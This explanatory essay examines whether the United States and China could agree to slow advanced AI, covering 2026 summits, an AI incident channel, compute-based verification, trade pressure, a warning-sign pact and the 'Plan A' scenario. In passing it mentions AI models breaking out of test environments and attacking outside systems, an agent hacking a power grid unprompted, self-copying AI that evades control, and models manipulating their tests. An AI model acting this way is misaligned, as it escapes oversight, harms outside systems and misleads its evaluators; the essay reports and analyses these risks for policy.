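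Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. He thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore thinks the United States should pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China is determined to race anyway, he thinks American companies should resume, but go only as fast as they must to stay ahead.

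## A possible agreement on AI between the United States and China

An agreement to slow advanced AI could begin with two governments, because the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else. Chatham House, a British international affairs institute, says the two together outspend the rest of the world on AI. But it considers cooperation on AI "near impossible" at present, and expects durable rules to emerge only in a crisis, when inaction clearly harms politicians more than coordination would.

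On this account, neither government has much reason to want an enforceable treaty. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself. China cannot accept inspections that would show outsiders its confidential training methods or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Both countries also hope to build superintelligence first because of the advantage it might give them.

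Even governments that wanted to act would face other barriers. The UN works by consensus, which tends to produce weak texts that it cannot enforce against powerful states. Regulators have far less money and expertise than AI companies. Britain promised its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major labs spend in a week. Governments also disagree about what AI systems can do, partly because companies control most of the tests.

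Much of this explains why nearly 200 countries are unlikely to agree, which matters less if two would be enough. The point about American incentives also overlooks that a treaty could restrain Chinese companies, which American law cannot do. Competition from those companies is the usual American reason for not slowing down. The objection about Chinese secrecy is more serious, but it depends on what inspectors would need to see.

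### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on one narrow limit: a human, not AI, must control the decision to use a nuclear weapon (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, an article from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising".

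American and European commentators expected less from Xi's visit to Washington that September. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted little agreement. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping deal to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opportunity for narrower cooperation on the worst risks.

Campbell was roughly right. In *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced a communication channel for AI incidents and an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November. According to China Economic Review's *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts* (2026), the White House announced the same two measures and added that the leaders would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The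 two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

None of this slows AI development, but an incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese electricity network without anyone telling it to. The Chinese government might think it was under attack, and American officials could use the channel to explain what had happened. A government that had ordered an attack would give the same explanation, so the channel would work better if each side also sent evidence, such as the agent's logs. The Chinese text does not define an incident or oblige either side to report one.

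Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement. In one, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second is much weaker, because once a person had ordered an operation, AI could choose every target in it. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

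Bessent said that competition would not affect this agreement, and that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI at the summit.

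China's leaders have responded to the American debate about slowing AI development by talking about control. In Washington, Xi said that both countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). According to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), the Chinese account of those talks also included an offer to work together against the misuse of AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks in Shenzhen. None of these remarks endorses slower development.

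Xi's words are weak evidence that China would restrain itself. China gives up little by saying them, and a country that is behind gains if the country ahead becomes more cautious. China's record at home is somewhat better evidence. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, China has in four years introduced the world's most extensive AI regulations, including compulsory registration and testing of models, without dramatically slowing innovation. The Chinese government can evidently impose rules on its AI companies, though it has not yet had to give up much progress to do so.

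Some people in Beijing may distrust arms control with the United States. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall describes telling someone at a meeting in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than ten years after the 1962 Cuban missile crisis to learn to cooperate on nuclear weapons. The other person replied that this "did not end well" for the Soviets. One remark doesn't establish a government's policy, but it suggests that Americans may find this precedent more encouraging than their rivals do.

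On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts may be useful, but the signatories cannot set the pace of AI development without the two leading countries.

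### What inspectors could check

Leaders are unlikely to seriously consider a slowdown unless they can tell whether the other side is keeping to it. Most proposals for checking this start with computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that advanced AI depends on computing power, and that governments can control where the hardware goes or change how it works. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make.

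Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. They could check a chip's location by sending it a coded message from a computer at a known site and timing the reply. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. But anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can make another device reply in its place.

The next step is to find out what the chips are doing. When many chips train one large model, they constantly exchange data, and devices on the cables between them can record the traffic. Inspectors can then rerun a sample of the work the owner declared and check whether the results match. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot of such a system on a single rack of chips. Amodo builds this equipment, so it has an interest in the idea, and one rack is much smaller than a data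 centre with hundreds of thousands of chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* also recommends a simpler method, in which inspectors work alongside the staff, examine the hardware and ask people what they are doing.

| What an agreement might limit | How the other side could check | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Makers' sales records, location checks, counts by inspectors | Chips that someone smuggled or bought before the records began |
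| Large data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | Many small sites working together as one |
| Large training runs | Devices on cables, reruns of declared work, inspectors on site | Runs disguised as other work, or just below the limit |
| Research on better algorithms | Interviews, audits, whistleblowers | Small teams and unpublished ideas |
| AI in weapons | Inspection of the weapons and their software | Software changes after the inspection |

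None of these methods has to catch every violation. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of catching a secret project, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time. But if all three relied on the same list of chips, they would not be independent, and a project using unlisted chips could escape all of them.

Most hardware checks don't require inspectors to read model weights, so Chatham House's objection about Chinese secrecy is weaker against a limit on computing power than against rules about the models themselves. Both governments would still have reason to worry that inspectors in a data centre could learn a good deal by accident or spy on purpose.

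Better algorithms are a harder problem, because they let developers train an equally capable model with fewer chips. If efficiency improved sixfold every year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 460 in three years. A fixed limit on computing power would then stop almost nothing, and an inspector might not notice a data centre that small. The two countries could lower the limit each year, but that would affect more and more ordinary users of computers. Or they could restrict research on algorithms, which would mean monitoring people and ideas as well as machines.

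American export controls may be making verification harder too. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the best Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy, because it is trying to build its own supply. As China makes more of its own chips, inspectors would learn less from American and Taiwanese sales records and depend more on access to Chinese factories.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) concludes that there are workable ways to verify some international agreements, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons. Trump and Xi's agreement in Shenzhen may therefore be one of the hardest to check. A drone looks the same whether or not a person approves its targets, and no army wants a rival to read its weapons' software.

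Harack also argues that research now can make later agreements cheaper and less of a threat to security, as better seismology did for limits on nuclear tests. The two countries could do some of this research together. Carnegie thinks both would gain from sharing AI tests and safeguards, and that the next advances may well come from China. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that such cooperation carries risks. Joint work on equipment for counting chips is probably safer than joint work on tests for dangerous abilities, because a good test may also show a developer how to produce the ability.

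### Who would stay ahead

Even with perfect verification, the two countries would still have to agree on what happens to the American lead. The four largest American cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, Chan told a congressional committee, while Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion over three years. If both countries stopped where they are, the United States would stay ahead for as long as the agreement lasted.

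*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept an agreement that puts it permanently in second place. In an earlier essay for Lawfare, Salib and Goldstein wrote that if one country's AI gave it unassailable military dominance and a war broke out, the other could face annihilation. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also ruled out lasting inequality in September, when he defined fairness between the two countries as "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage" (Xinhua, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). He was speaking about relations in general, but the principle is hard to reconcile with Bessent's insistence on an American lead.

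Salib and Goldstein therefore want the United States to be ready to sharply restrict trade with China unless China accepts a mutual slowdown. In terms of the two games at the start, the threat would lower the payoff for racing alone. If the loss of trade reduces that payoff from 4 to 2, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which each side restrains itself if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

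A threat of trade restrictions would have to be believable, and China can retaliate. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* points out that China has become less dependent on the American market and has already withheld critical minerals and magnets that American industry needs. The ozone agreement's trade restrictions worked partly because countries outside it faced a growing group of members and had little means of retaliating. A trade war between two countries of similar economic weight would hurt both. Trade pressure also wouldn't reduce China's fear of being at America's mercy if it came second in AI. If China signed only to protect its exports and still had that fear, it would have a strong motive to cheat.

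*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) describes a pact that might avoid this problem. Shlomit Wagman used to chair the risk group of the international body that fights money laundering. She thinks the two governments should agree only on which catastrophes neither wants, such as AI that copies itself and evades control, and stop looking for shared values or a general limit on the speed of AI development.

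The two countries would agree in advance on warning signs, which might include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their tests, or a sudden rise in a developer's use of chips. If one of these signs appeared and safeguards were not keeping up, specified kinds of development would have to slow or stop. Wagman accepts that nobody could verify compliance perfectly. The aim is to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement is the better choice.

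Such a pact would probably affect the leading country first. American companies would reach a warning sign before Chinese ones and have to slow down, while Chinese companies could continue until they reached it too. That would make the pact more attractive to China than a freeze, and harder for an American president to sign. It would also give companies a reason to hide warning signs. Outsiders can see extra chips, but if a model tries to manipulate its tests, perhaps only the people running those tests will know.

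The AI Futures Project goes further and proposes that the United States deliberately give up its lead. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed scenario of this proposal, called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The two countries also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a form of deterrence in which each could destroy the other's computing power. They develop AI slowly, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, though they think it "plausible enough to aim for".

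Publishing all research would help each side see the other's work and make it much less likely that either would be stuck permanently in second place. It would also give new algorithms to any secret project, and if the agreement collapsed, dozens of companies could race from near the front, instead of the few that can now. By the plan's estimate, though, a secret project would have less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and moving fast enough to win. With a 10% chance, cheating would be worthwhile only if victory were worth more than nine times what the cheat would lose by failing.

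A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China would gain from cheating whatever happened, because the agreement would slow the United States down. But China would get that benefit even if it kept its promises, and it would risk losing it by running a secret project, since the Americans would speed up again if they discovered the project. The American slowdown is therefore more a reason for China to sign than to cheat. It could still worry Americans who think China would gain the most from the agreement.

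The United States might also be able to start slowing down alone. *America First* observes that people who know how hard global coordination is may not try, and asks whether the Chinese are close enough to overtake an America that slowed down. Lifland and colleagues argue that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from the answers of American models and can steal American methods. If so, the United States would lose less by slowing down alone than it seems, and the belief threshold is lower. This depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. Carnegie's researchers stress how inventive Chinese developers have been with far less computing power, which suggests they would keep making progress.

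### Whether there could be enough for both

The proposals so far try to make racing less attractive. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that advanced AI could also give both countries a reason to share. In his view, it might create so much wealth that each side would gain far more from the growth than from taking the other's share.

If the value of resources rises with their logarithm, every doubling is worth the same. A country that goes from owning half of the world's resources to owning all of them gains one doubling. If the world's resources grow a thousandfold and the country keeps its half, it gains about ten doublings, since ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. On this measure, the growth is worth about ten times as much to the country as total victory.

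That alone doesn't make sharing the better choice, because a country that won the race might get the growth as well, for a total of eleven doublings. The argument for sharing works when racing puts the growth itself at risk, through a war or an AI that nobody can control. Suppose a country is certain to win, but the race might destroy all the new wealth and leave the country where it is today. Sharing is worth ten doublings, so racing is worse once the chance of that loss exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. If AI merely doubled the world's resources, the threshold would be 50%. The more growth AI would bring, the less risk a country should take to get all of it.

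A country that lost the race and ended up with 1% of the world's resources instead of half would be worse off by about 5.6 doublings. Even if racing were safe, the country would have to be about 85% sure of winning to prefer the race.

A slowdown would not have to delay all the benefits of AI either. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about Plan A, report that the plan's slowdown would still bring extraordinarily fast economic growth.

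But rivals also want power and security, which depend on how strong each is compared with the other. If both countries become a thousand times richer and build a thousand times as many weapons, neither is safer. A government that cares only about its share of military power gains nothing from the ten doublings, and again faces the situation that worries Salib and Goldstein. Abundance would improve security only if it made defence easier than attack, and nobody knows whether advanced AI will do that.

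Sharing would also require the country leading in AI to promise not to take the other's half of a much larger total once it could. That promise would be hard to keep, and the other country would have to trust it. Drexler's argument gives both governments a good reason to want an agreement, but they would still need the inspections and some limit on how far either could get ahead.

In Trump's view, whoever wins in AI wins everything, so no result can suit both sides. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it hard for them to take aggressive action together. To change their minds, leaders would probably have to doubt that winning would be safe or lasting and also believe that sharing was worth a great deal.

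### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House expects a crisis to bring about cooperation after argument has failed to. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* says many people who work on AI safety similarly hope that the danger will become obvious, the American government will "wake up", and a treaty with China will suddenly become a serious proposal. The events of 2026 give this some support. Soon after AI models broke out of test environments and attacked outside systems, the two governments met at the Washington summit and agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

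But governments can draw different lessons from a crisis. Bessent already treats cyberattacks that use Chinese models as a reason for the United States to stay ahead. If an AI system caused a disaster and each country blamed the other, both might race harder. A government might also recognize the power of AI before it took the danger seriously, and conclude that it had to have the most powerful system first.

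Leaders who wanted an agreement within weeks of a crisis could verify it only with the equipment, inspectors and draft rules that already existed. If those took three years to develop and nobody had begun, a frightened government might ban large training runs and have no way to check whether its rival had done the same. If the first real crisis were a superintelligence that nobody could control, there might be no later chance to negotiate.

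So even someone who agrees with Chatham House about the timing has good reason to work on an agreement now. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could ask their officials to test monitoring equipment on one data centre in each country. The test would slow neither country down, and it would show both governments how much the equipment can detect and how much confidential information it exposes.
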